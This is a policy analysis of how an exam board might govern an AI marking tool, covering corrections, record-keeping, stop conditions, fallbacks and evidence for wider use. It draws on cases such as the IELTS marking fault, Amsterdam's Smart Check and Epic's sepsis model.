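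It is harder to justify lowering the marks of people who didn't ask for a review. Under Ofqual's rules, if a school asks for a review of the board's adjustments to its coursework marks, no pupil's grade can fall, because the school is unlikely to get permission from everyone. The rules don't give this protection when a board discovers its own error after issuing a result. The invented board should therefore warn candidates that a correction can raise or lower their grade, and look for errors early, before candidates make plans based on a wrong grade.

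### Look-back reviews

An exam board that investigates the cause of a single complaint can find a fault that affects thousands of people. Ofqual requires boards to extend a review to other students' papers when the review raises doubts about the accuracy of their results.

#### The Massachusetts essays

The Lowell teacher who exposed the Massachusetts fault reported it to the school's principal and district leaders in July 2025, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. One had wrongly received 0, and the other two scores seemed to be off by one point and two points.

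The state's contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The distribution of scores in randomly selected batches of essays was also rechecked. The state said the problem affected an average of one or two students per district across 145 districts, but its total of about 1,400 essays works out to nearly ten essays per district. The state resolved the problem in early August, before families received full reports in the autumn.

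One teacher's complaint therefore helped pupils across the state, and the correction came before the results were final. But checking the distribution of scores was a weak way to look for other errors. It can reveal a batch with too many zeros, but would probably miss scattered essays whose scores are wrong by one or two points, like two of the three in Lowell.

The correction also depended on somebody looking at the essays during the summer holidays. The *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* from Massachusetts's education department (DESE) gave districts four working days, from 6 to 11 August, to report discrepancies in the preliminary student results. The Lowell teacher had raised the problem about three weeks earlier.

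Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check 10% of essays might not be enough for high-stakes results, but the share seems to have stayed the same. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, last updated on 26 September 2025, still gives 10% for grades 3 to 8. In grade 10, a person and the computer both score every essay.

#### Two years of wrong IELTS results

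A computer marked on-screen listening and reading answers in IELTS, an English test used for university entry and visas, by comparing them with lists written by experts, without any machine learning. Ofqual found that the computer had mis-marked 93,865 responses in tests taken between August 2023 and September 2025. The provider, Cambridge English, discovered the fault only when it updated its error-monitoring system.

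Cambridge English corrected the listening or reading results of 62,794 people. The overall score changed for 21,717 of them, nearly always by half a point on a scale of 0 to 9, and 1,115 of those scores fell. The company spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation, a support line and measures to prevent a repeat, and Ofqual fined it £875,000. An applicant who missed a university place in autumn 2023 would have waited about two years for the right score. The case is also a reason to apply these safeguards to rule-based software.

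#### How to run the search

The board first finds the cause, then uses its records to list every answer the fault could have affected. Suppose the tool gives 2 marks to every answer for one afternoon, and 20,000 answers pass through before the next morning's planted cases reveal the fault. In that time, the tool flags only answers to which examiners gave 0 or 4, so it would miss an examiner who gave 3 marks to an answer worth 1.

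The board repairs the tool, runs it on the 20,000 answers again and sends any new disagreements to second examiners. At the usual rate of about 2%, they would have roughly 400 answers to mark, which would take about seven hours. If the tool had been deciding results, examiners would have had to mark all 20,000 again, which would take about 330 hours.

The list may be too short if the fault began earlier than the board thinks. To check, the board examines 300 randomly chosen answers from the hours just before and after the fault. If the fault affected none of them, it probably affected fewer than 1% of the answers in those hours. If it affected any, the board widens the search and takes another sample.

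A board can also recheck past results when nobody has found a fault or complained. The Texas Tribune's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that Texas gave about 27,200 students extra credit and lowered nobody's score in an annual check of short typed answers in 2026. The state's automated scoring engine had marked none of these answers.

### Telling others about the error

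A corrected certificate is of limited use if a college has already rejected the candidate because of the old one. In 2006 the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test in the United States, announced that a processing fault had lowered the scores of about 4,000 students. Klein (2006), in *Processing Glitch on SAT Forces Rescoring of Some Tests*, reports that the College Board sent colleges a list of affected applicants and asked them to review those applicants' files. Many colleges were due to announce their decisions a few weeks later, so some could still consider the new scores.

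The hypothetical exam board should also contact each school or college that received the wrong result and ask it to reconsider any decision based on that result. Leaving this to 16-year-old candidates would favour those with confident parents.

The report to the authorising body should explain what caused the fault, when it began, how many results the board changed in each direction and why monitoring didn't find it sooner. At the invented board, the reviewer from outside the project writes this report for the director, so that the managers who ran the tool don't describe their own failure. The stop conditions determine whether the tool stays in use in the meantime.

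### Academic judgement in English universities

A university that can't show who decided a mark may face a legal problem as well. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, can't consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. The courts have taken much the same view. A student who thinks her essay deserved 65 instead of 58 therefore can't ask the OIA or a court to decide what it was worth.

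In October 2026, Jim Dickinson argued in Wonkhe that universities could lose this protection if they use AI to mark. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. If software gave the 58 and no expert formed a view of the essay, there may be no academic judgement to protect. The OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

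The contrary view is that a human signature is enough. Dickinson quotes a vice-provost who wrote that judgement stays "firmly with the educator" when an academic checks the AI's work. On this view, an academic who approves a mark suggested by software has adopted it as her own, as she might one suggested by a junior colleague. Universities can take some encouragement from a 2025 OIA case in which an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI-detection tool.

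Dickinson replies that a marker's account would be different if AI were officially part of the process. The marker would have to say that she had checked a mark, and people who check a mark tend to accept it. Dickinson also points out that the AI's first pass saves time only if the academic doesn't really think the mark through again.

The signature is a good argument if the academic read the essay and was free to reject the mark, but a poor one if the log shows she approved forty essays in twenty minutes. Dickinson's article is commentary, not a ruling, so universities can't yet be sure which view will prevail. Even if the protection is lost, outsiders might not set marks, since the OIA could recommend that an academic mark the work. A university can reduce the risk by having academics record their own mark before they see the AI's.

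School exams could raise a similar problem. Ofqual's test for reviews is whether a trained marker using reasonable academic judgement could have given the mark. If software decided the marks in routine cases, a reviewer might uphold a mark because a reasonable examiner could have given it, even though no examiner had considered the answer.

### Records that can reconstruct a result

To investigate a disputed mark, the board needs four kinds of record.

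| Record | Contents | What the board can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The scan and the recognised text | Whether the software misread the handwriting |
| Version | The model snapshot, handwriting recognition version, prompt, settings and mark scheme | Which other answers the same arrangement marked |
| Output | The tool's mark on the first completed run, with the time and scanning centre | Whether the tool was wrong, and when the fault began |
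| Human action | Each person's mark, the credited points, the time spent, what she could see and the reason for any change | Whose mark became the result, and whether that person formed her own view |

The board can't replace the stored output by running the tool again later. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by then, and even the same model may give a different mark.

A year is too short a time to keep these records. The IELTS fault lasted about 25 months before Cambridge English found it, so a provider that deleted records after 12 months would have lost the evidence for more than half of that period. Three years would have covered it, and seems a reasonable minimum where the law doesn't set a longer one. Because the records include personal answers and a leak could harm candidates, the board should limit who can see them and delete them after three years unless a complaint or look-back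 review is still open.

### The board's correction clause

The invented board sets these deadlines in its authorisation.

| Step | What the board must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell candidates what the tool does and how to ask for a review | When they enter the exam, and again with their results |
| Reason | Give the candidate or her school the marked answers and the credited points | Three working days after a request |
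| Review | Have an examiner who took no part in the marking, and has not seen the tool's mark, review the answer without charge | Ten working days after a request, or five if a college place depends on it |
| Correction | Issue the new result and explain the change | Two working days after the review |
| Look-back review | List everyone the same fault could have affected, then have examiners correct their marks | List within five working days of finding the fault, corrections within twenty |
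| Notice to others | Ask every school or college that received the wrong result to reconsider its decision | Two working days after each correction |
| Report | Inform the director and Ofqual of the fault, then publish the outside reviewer's full report without naming candidates | Same day for the first notice, thirty working days for the full report |

It adds the following conditions:

A review may raise or lower a mark. If a look-back review finds that a result was too high, the director decides within five working days whether to lower it, following Ofqual's guidance and considering what the candidate has already done based on that result. The board keeps the input, version, output and human action for every answer for three years after results day, or longer if a complaint or look-back review is still open. It keeps the history of each corrected result for as long as the result itself.

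## Setting stop conditions and a fallback

When an alarm sounds at the invented board, the analyst tells the director and the outside reviewer, but nothing yet requires anyone to switch the tool off. The authorisation therefore needs stop conditions, which are events or measured values, set in advance, that require the board to suspend use. It also needs a fallback, which is how examiners will assess answers while the tool is suspended. Without a fallback, a manager who sees the tool failing on day 10 has to choose between wrong results and late ones, and will probably look for reasons to keep it running.

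### Events, limits and dates

Some events justify a stop without any statistics, because they show the board that something is wrong even if it doesn't know how many marks are affected. Examples are an intruder getting into the marking system, the supplier returning a model version that isn't in the annex, or every answer from candidates who type receiving 0.

After such an event, stopping the tool quickly matters more than having a senior person make the decision. If the tool marks 50,000 answers in a ten-hour day, it will mark another 5,000 during an hour spent trying to reach the director on a Saturday. Any centre manager should therefore be able to stop it. The board's software can also stop it automatically when the version returned doesn't match the one listed in the annex.

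A measured limit, such as 8 serious errors in one day's sample, is less certain, because chance or a mistake in the reference marks can also produce that number. The board therefore pauses the tool on the day of the alarm, and the reviewer has until the end of the next day to recount the errors and read them. The director then decides whether to restart the tool. If she has not decided by that deadline, it stays off, so that a busy or reluctant director cannot keep it running by doing nothing.

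An expiry date ends use of the tool even if nobody has found a fault, so the people who want to continue have to make the case for doing so. But if the director signs a twelve-month authorisation in May, it will expire the following May, too late to recruit examiners for the summer, and she will be under pressure to renew it whatever the evidence. The board should therefore start its review in January.

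A stop should cover all use of the tool until someone has found the cause. If the cause is a typing mistake in the mark scheme for question 4, the tool can resume checking the other nine questions. If a fault affects only one group of candidates, the board can exclude that group from the tool's checks and give its answers to a second human marker.

### How many false alarms to accept

A cautious limit often stops the tool when nothing is wrong, while a relaxed one lets more people receive wrong results before the tool is stopped. The right balance depends on how good the fallback is.

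Suppose the tool has reached sole use, so its marks are final. It normally makes serious errors on 0.1% of answers, and the examiners who would replace it make them on 1%. A fault raises the tool's rate to 3%. Stopping it then prevents (3% − 1%) × 50,000 = 1,000 serious errors a day. If the alarm is false, stopping adds (1% − 0.1%) × 50,000 = 450 a day. Let p be the probability that the fault is real. Stopping reduces the expected number of errors if:

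> p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 450

This is true when p is above 31%, so the board should stop even if the alarm is more likely to be false than real.

To estimate p, the board also needs to know how common faults are. Suppose an alarm much like the board's four-day alarm catches 78% of faults and sounds in 3% of four-day windows without a fault. If one window in 50 contains a fault, about 35% of alarms will be real. Stopping would still be the better choice, even though most alarms would be false.

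If the fault had raised the tool's serious error rate only to 0.8%, stopping the tool would increase serious errors from 400 a day to 500. But on the first day nobody knows how large the fault is, whether it is growing or whether its errors all fall on the same few schools. The board can hold the marks for a day while the reviewer investigates, rather than guess. Exam results are still weeks away, so a day's wait harms nobody. A hospital has less freedom to wait, because a patient may be waiting for the scan.

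The decision is even easier this summer because the tool only checks examiners. The board can stop it at every alarm and run the check later on the answers it missed.

### Waiting results and restarts

When the board stops the tool, it also has to decide what to do with answers the tool has already handled. The tool marks planted cases every morning, and any answer it has handled since the last morning it marked them correctly is suspect. This summer, those answers go back into the queue for checking. If the tool were giving final marks, the board would withhold those marks until examiners had marked the answers. Results that candidates have already received need a look-back review.

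A restart should require more evidence than a stop. The reviewer first records the cause, because a fault that disappears unexplained may return. The tool must then pass its acceptance check and repeat the silent trial's test on 3,000 answers from the backlog, with the same limit of 20 serious errors. Ten senior examiners could do the marking in two days, at about ten hours each.

The board must also limit the number of attempts. A tool whose true rate of serious errors is 1% has about a 3.5% chance of passing this test by luck. If the supplier may adjust it and try five times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 16%. Two failures should therefore end its use for the summer.

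### What a failed marking system costs

In 2026, a marking failure not caused by AI delayed the results of England's SATs, the national tests that pupils take at the end of primary school. The exam company Pearson had taken over the £180 million contract and built a new online platform for human markers. *SATs markers given more time and money due to online glitches* (Kenney, 2026) reports that faults during training locked markers out of questions they were able to mark, and that some waited up to a minute between questions. Pearson gave markers four more days and raised their pay by 20% for papers marked after 3 June.

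These measures weren't enough. Tens of thousands of questions remained after the extended deadline (Booth, 2026, *Ongoing SATs marking delays prompt nationalisation call*), and Pearson asked maths markers to help with the grammar papers. Pearson had told the government's testing agency about the problems at the end of May and assured the agency that it could solve them. On the evening of 1 July, Pearson admitted that it would miss results day on 7 July, and the new date was 16 July. Booth's *SATs results delayed by Pearson marking fiasco* adds that schools in Leicester and Leicestershire would receive their results only after the end of term.

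The government had about a month's warning, but the reported remedies all relied on the failing platform. Ministers considered financial penalties and cancelling the contract, but cancelling it in July would not get any papers marked. Penalties may deter the next supplier, and there is a precedent from 2008, when ETS Europe had to repay £24.1 million of nearly £40 million after late test results.

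A fallback must work without the system it replaces. If the hypothetical board's reserve examiners had to use the same platform as the tool, one fault could stop both the tool and the examiners. Even a short delay would matter, because an examiner who marks 60 answers an hour spends a minute on each, and a one-minute wait between answers would halve her output.

The fallback also has to fit the rest of the assessment. In 2025, Pearson replaced its planned second A-level maths paper with a contingency paper, because students might have been able to predict the original questions. The contingency paper was not designed to go with the first paper, so together they tested some topics too much and others too little. Just over 75,000 students sat the exams. Ofqual accepted Pearson's analysis that any effect on results was too small to be statistically significant, but still publicly rebuked Pearson.

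A similar mismatch could arise if examiners replace a marking tool halfway through the summer. If they are 0.1 marks harsher per answer, a candidate they mark on a ten-answer, 40-mark paper will score 1 mark lower than an equally good candidate whom the tool marked earlier. The board should compare the two sets of marks before it sets grade boundaries.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam could stop its tool without delaying anyone, because it still employed the caseworkers the tool was meant to assist. The city had developed the tool, a model called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag matters even if the applicant eventually gets the money. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a higher share of them.

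Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an early test that had no consequences for applicants. The model wrongly selected people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city changed how it weighted cases in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. In 2023 it tried the model on live applications, nearly 1,600 of them according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The model also led to more investigations, but it was only about as good as caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

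In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives September 2023 as the tool's end date, so the trial period seems to have already run out, and he was refusing an extension. The staff wanted about twelve more months, and it was up to them to persuade him. An expiry date is useful because it requires the people who want to continue to make the case for it.

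The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claims about performance contradict those of Lighthouse Reports, but the findings on bias may be compatible. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

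The alderman's stated reason was that the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, a condition no pilot could have met. The city would have done better to set a maximum gap and calculate how many applications were needed to measure it. Based on the figures above, a pilot would need about 6,400 applications, four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference.

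Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that the stop sent the city back to a process with biases of its own. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. He is right that a stop is never neutral, but the alderman's decision still seems sensible if the model led to more investigations without finding more problems, because there should be evidence that a new tool improves on the old process. The city's follow-up has been weaker, because it promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

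Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the pilot applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced them, which left the city unable to compare the model with caseworkers. An authorising body should keep handling some cases through the old process during any trial, or it won't know whether stopping the tool would make things better or worse.

### How many examiners to keep in reserve

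If the invented board's tool stops at the end of day 10, 500,000 of the million answers remain. The calculation assumes that an examiner marks 60 answers an hour for six hours, or 360 a day. If the tool had been giving the final marks for all 100,000 candidates, the board would need this many examiners to finish by day 20:

| Assumption added at each step | Answers to mark | Working days | Examiners in reserve |
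|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts the next morning | 500,000 | 10 | 139 |
| The board needs two days to assemble them | 500,000 | 8 | 174 |
| They also re-mark the two days before the stop | 600,000 | 8 | 209 |
| Only 85% of them are available | 600,000 | 8 | 246 |

The realistic figure is well above the simple one, and it holds only if the reserve examiners trained on this year's questions before marking began. A board that starts training them on day 11 will need more people or a later results day.

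The board must subtract the cost of keeping 246 people available from what it expects to save. This cost is another reason to limit the number of candidates at each stage. When the tool first decides routine cases, in the fourth summer at the earliest, it may do so for only 10,000 candidates, and a reserve of about 25 people would be enough.

This summer, stopping the tool removes only the check on examiners' marks, and the board can store the answers and run the repaired tool on them later. The remaining 500,000 answers would take ten days at the tested rate of 50,000 a day. If the board needs final marks by day 25, the tool must restart by the morning of day 16, which leaves five days for the repair and the restart test.

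If the tool misses that date, the board can still use some second examiners. It booked enough to mark 60,000 answers and expects to have used about 25,000 of these second marks by day 10. Another 15,000 are needed for answers that require two examiners anyway, which leaves about 20,000. Assigning these at random would catch about 200 serious errors, whereas the tool would have caught roughly 3,600. The board can catch more than 200 by using the daily reference marks to find the questions on which examiners make the most mistakes. If two of the ten questions account for half the errors, using all 20,000 second marks on those two would catch about 500.

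That is a poor substitute, but it leaves candidates no worse off than before the board had the tool. Marking every remaining answer twice would need 139 extra examiners for ten days, and the board can reasonably decide not to pay for them.

### Legal duties to stop

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the EU AI Act requires organisations to suspend their use of a high-risk AI system when they have reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may present a risk as the Act defines it. They must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

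The word "may" means that a board doesn't have to prove that the tool has harmed anyone. But the article gives no error rate and no criteria for a restart, so two boards with identical figures could reach opposite decisions. The authorisation can settle this by stating that either of the board's alarms counts as a reason to consider that the tool may present a risk.

In the United States, OMB requires federal agencies to have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level until they bring it into compliance. If they can't properly reduce the risk, they must stop using it. The 2025 memorandum gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Friedler and Selbst (2026) note in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that OMB set minimum risk practices under both the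 Biden and Trump administrations.

An authorisation needs both the American and the European triggers for stopping a tool. The American rule can stop a tool that has harmed nobody if the agency skipped a required safeguard, and the European duty can stop a tool even if its paperwork is in order. The authorisation should also adopt the memorandum's instruction to "safely discontinue" AI, quoted in a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, because switching off a benefits tool overnight with nobody to process the claims may leave people without money for food.

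### Pressures against stopping

By the time a tool fails, many people have reasons to keep it. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on consultants. Stopping couldn't recover that money, so the spending had no bearing on whether to continue, but the people who spent it may find this hard to accept. The director can make stopping easier by publishing the stop conditions before the first use, so that she is keeping a promise when she stops the tool rather than admitting a mistake.

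Losing examiners is a more serious obstacle, because those the board hasn't hired for three summers will have found other work. Paying them a retainer helps, but they also need practice, so the board should give every reserve examiner some live marking each year. Texas does this in effect by having people score at least a quarter of its answers.

Supplier contracts can make a stop expensive. Suppose the board pays 10p an answer and has guaranteed 900,000 answers. If it stops at 500,000, it owes £40,000 for answers the tool never marks, on top of the examiners' pay. The contract should let the board suspend the tool at any time without a minimum charge, and should make the supplier pay for the reserve examiners if the stop was the supplier's fault.

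A long contract also weakens the customer's position after a failure. England's arrangements for primary tests run until after the 2029 tests (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers to consider extra 'safeguards' for SATs contracts*). Ministers are considering extra safeguards for future procurements, but schools still depend on Pearson. In November, Pearson apologised for a further delay, this time to SATs documents, which were released three weeks late (Kenney, 2026, *Technical problems see SATs forms released three weeks late*).

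Optimism may be the hardest pressure to resist. Pearson insisted for weeks that results would be on time, and may have believed it. With a fixed date for switching to the fallback, nobody has to judge whether the supplier's latest assurance is sincere.

### The board's stop and fallback clause

The invented board adds these terms to its authorisation.

| | Single event | Measured limit | Expiry date |
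|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A security breach, an unapproved version, a forbidden use, or a fault affecting a whole group, question or centre | 8 serious errors in one day's check, 17 over four days, or more than 6% of answers needing a second examiner | Twelve months after signature |
| Who decides | Any centre manager, the senior examiner or the outside reviewer | The reviewer pauses use, then the director decides | Nobody, unless the director signs a renewal |
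| Speed | Within one hour | Pause on the same day, decision by the end of the next | Automatic, with a review from January |
| Extent | All use, until the reviewer confirms a narrower cause | All use, until the reviewer confirms a narrower cause | All use |
| Waiting answers | Return to the queue if the tool handled them after the last correct planted cases | The same | Go to examiners only |
| Results already issued | Look-back review | Look-back review if the limit reflects a real fault | Stand, unless the review finds a fault |
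| Restart | A recorded cause, a passed acceptance check, at most 20 serious errors in 3,000 backlog answers, and the director's signature | The same, or the reviewer's written finding that the alarm was false and the director's signature | A new authorisation |

The fallback follows in words:

If the tool stops, examiners continue to mark every answer on a platform that does not depend on it. The board stores the unchecked answers for the tool to check once it is repaired. If the tool has not restarted by the morning of day 16, the board leaves it off for the rest of the summer and sends 20,000 answers to second examiners, chosen from the questions with the most examiner errors. Two failed restart tests also end its use for the summer. The supplier may not charge for answers the tool does not mark. Before any stage in which the tool gives final marks, the director must have a signed list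 of trained reserve examiners, with enough people to finish the marking on time if the tool stops on day 10. The board rehearses switching to this fallback every spring.

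## Whether wider use should require new evidence

Suppose the invented board's tool performs well in its first summer on its ten science questions. The head of operations says it has already proved itself, and asks to use it for the geography paper, for candidates at overseas schools, and later in a role where its marks count towards results. Each of these would be an expansion, meaning any use beyond the authorised scope, including greater reliance on the tool for the same task. The director has to decide how much of last summer's evidence still applies, and whether to test this before or during the expansion.

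### Strict, permissive and proportionate views

On the strict view, every new use needs its own evidence before it begins. Ofqual quotes the assessment researchers Bennett and Zhang, who argued in 2015 that nobody could justify a scoring program in general, because it may behave differently with other question types or candidates. Ofqual believes much of this still applies to language models, so in its working paper it finds no general case for AI marking and asks for evidence specific to the qualification.

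Schneider and colleagues, whose 2023 work Ofqual also discusses, are stricter still. They recommend checking a tool on answers from each exam, even if it has already passed a large independent test. They admit this is a "major hurdle", because people must mark some of the new answers, which takes away much of the saving.

Ofqual is clear that evidence must relate to the right candidates, but finds it "less clear-cut" whether every task needs its own evidence. If trials showed that a tool performed very consistently across variations of one question type, an exam board could use the results as part of its case for using the tool on similar, untested questions. The board would also need an expert explanation of why the tool should mark those questions correctly.

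The permissive view is that an organisation may expand use of a tool on the evidence it has and watch the results. Medicine has long allowed this through off-label use, in which a doctor may generally prescribe an approved medicine for a condition or age group that the regulator didn't consider. Patients can then benefit without waiting for a new trial, which may never be run for an old, cheap drug.

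In assessment, the e-Assessment Association (eAA), a professional body whose members include exam organisations and technology providers, comes closest to this view. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that evidence should include "real operational experience" alongside rigorous evaluation and collaboration, and that regulation should develop with the evidence instead of holding up progress. Because human markers get tired and drift from the standard, the association thinks the right question is whether AI can make assessment more accurate and fairer, not whether AI is perfect.

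The e-Assessment Association's position is more moderate than off-label prescribing, since it never proposes that boards expand without testing. Its best evidence is also thin. The Association describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and passed low-confidence responses to people. It doesn't name the project or say how large the disagreements were. On the invented board's paper, a 9% disagreement rate would affect 90,000 answers, and the director would need to know whether the tool was out by one mark or four.

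The association also treats Ofqual's July 2026 update as a sign that the debate has moved on from whether AI has a place in assessment. A board should not read that much into it, because Ofqual's announcement, which BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reposted as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, states that the regulatory approach "remains the same". RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* observes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow. RM would gain from faster adoption, since it sells a marking platform and is adding AI marking to it.

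On the proportionate view, the evidence required should depend on the change and its risk. Bennett and Zhang hold both this view and the strict one, which are compatible because a board can require some new evidence for every use but much less where little can go wrong. According to Ofqual, they want more evidence for a tool that gives the only score than for one that checks a human's score, and more still if its score largely determines the final result. Both views conflict with the permissive view on whether candidates should be exposed to a new use before it has been tested.

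| What the choice depends on | Favours testing first | Favours expanding and watching |
|---|---|---|
| How well performance carries over | It varies between sites, groups or tasks | It has been stable across many of them |
| Harm from errors | Errors are serious or hard to reverse | People can correct errors before they matter |
| The cost of delay | A test fits into a quiet period | Testing means another year of the old system's mistakes |
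| Evidence from use | Only flagged or disputed cases get checked | A random, blind check runs from the first day |

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, a company that supplies electronic health records, built a model to warn staff which patients may develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model based on Epic's own evidence.

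The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

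Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, independently tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

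Epic and the researchers tested the model at different sites, but they also measured different things, so the change of site may not fully explain why their results differed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical use. An exam board could have the same problem if a supplier honestly reports that its tool's marks match those of classroom teachers, when the board needs them to match those of senior examiners.

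Later tests confirmed the weak average but found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies, one covering nine hospital systems, with 922,754 cases in total, and reports an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, as good as Epic had reported. Some of this variation may arise because researchers can judge the model on each patient's highest score or on every prediction it makes. Even so, a hospital could not have predicted from the average alone whether its own result would be near the top or bottom of the range.

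Epic's model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions lost much less performance in independent studies than its sepsis model did. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 from one site, and the pooled AUC was 0.70 in the same review, across five independent studies with 145,595 cases. This evidence is weaker than the sepsis result because there were significant concerns about bias in three of the five studies. Still, a hospital that trusted the sepsis model because the same company's readmission model had worked would have made a mistake.

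#### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas the new one is trained on each hospital's own data. Its training also uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

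These figures are far better, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from local training and how much from the new definition or method. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and a large share of the alerts were wrong. The researchers advise each hospital to validate the model locally. Local training makes this more necessary because each hospital ends up with a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is only indirect evidence about the model at another.

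False alarms can also make up a larger share of a model's flags in a new setting, even if the model performs its task as well as before. Suppose the invented board's tool flags 75% of examiners' serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of their correct marks. If examiners make serious errors on 1% of 100,000 answers, the tool flags 750 errors and 990 correct marks. If they make serious errors on only 0.1% of answers to an easier paper, it flags 75 errors and 999 correct marks. The share of flags that identify real errors falls from 43% to 7%. Second examiners who find nothing wrong in 13 out of 14 flagged answers may stop looking carefully. The board should therefore measure examiners' error rate on the new paper as well as the tool's.

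### Questions the tool has never marked

A marking tool can rely on a feature of answers that predicts marks well for one question but poorly for the next. Ofqual cites Dorsey and colleagues, who point out that human and automated marks can correlate highly even when they depend on different features of an answer. For example, longer answers to "Explain why the metal spoon feels colder" usually earn more marks, so a tool that rewards length will look accurate. If the next exam paper has "State the main reason and give one example", length will be a much poorer guide.

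Recent language models have marked answers well without having marked examples for the same questions. The best models in the GCSE benchmark and the Estonian essay study matched human markers or came close. In an earlier study reported by Ofqual, Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched expert markers on short answers with no extra training and little work on the prompt, but they recommended it only for low-stakes tasks.

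Other tests went badly, such as the physics study in which a model's ranking of essays had almost nothing in common with the human ranking. Ofqual also describes an essay-scoring test by Johnson and Zhang in which GPT-4o, with no examples in its prompt, predicted the writer's ethnicity better than the essay's score. GPT-4o is now an old model and its successors may not share this fault, but a board can run the same test on its own tool.

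How well the good results predict performance on unseen questions also depends more on the number of questions tested than on the number of answers. A tool that fails on a quarter of all questions of this type has about a 6% chance of passing on ten chosen at random. So if the tool passes on all ten of the board's questions, the board still can't safely rule out a failure rate of around one question in four, even if it has tested 300 answers to each. The GCSE benchmark had eight English questions, and a tool that passed on all eight could still fail on nearly a third of such questions.

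To be 95% confident that the tool fails on fewer than 5% of such questions, the board needs about 60 questions without a failure. It can test that many without using more answers in total, by taking 50 answers to each of 60 questions from past papers instead of 300 answers to each of ten. Fifty answers are enough to expose a gross failure, since a tool that makes serious errors on 10% of answers to a question has only a 0.5% chance of making none in 50. However, an error rate of 2% would go unnoticed more than a third of the time. A board that wants to use the tool on new questions each year should therefore test it on many different questions. To let the tool decide marks on a particular question, the board also needs to test it on more answers to that question.

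Marking the same type of question can become a new use over time. Ofqual notes that changes to the curriculum, teaching or mix of students can make old evidence less relevant. A system trained on one year's examiner marks also keeps applying that year's standards, even if examiners have since come to value different answers.

### General-purpose models

Some people will object that testing an AI tool on each question made sense only when each question had its own program. A general-purpose language model can mark physics, history and Estonian essays without separate training for each. If it has done well on hundreds of varied tasks, testing it again on a new paper may seem like a formality.

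A board that knows only that a tool did well on a hundred other exams should expect it to do better on the next exam than a program built for a single question, so the board may reasonably start with a smaller test. Many of the pessimistic studies in Ofqual's working paper used models from 2023 and 2024, and the newer GCSE results are better than most of those studies would have suggested.

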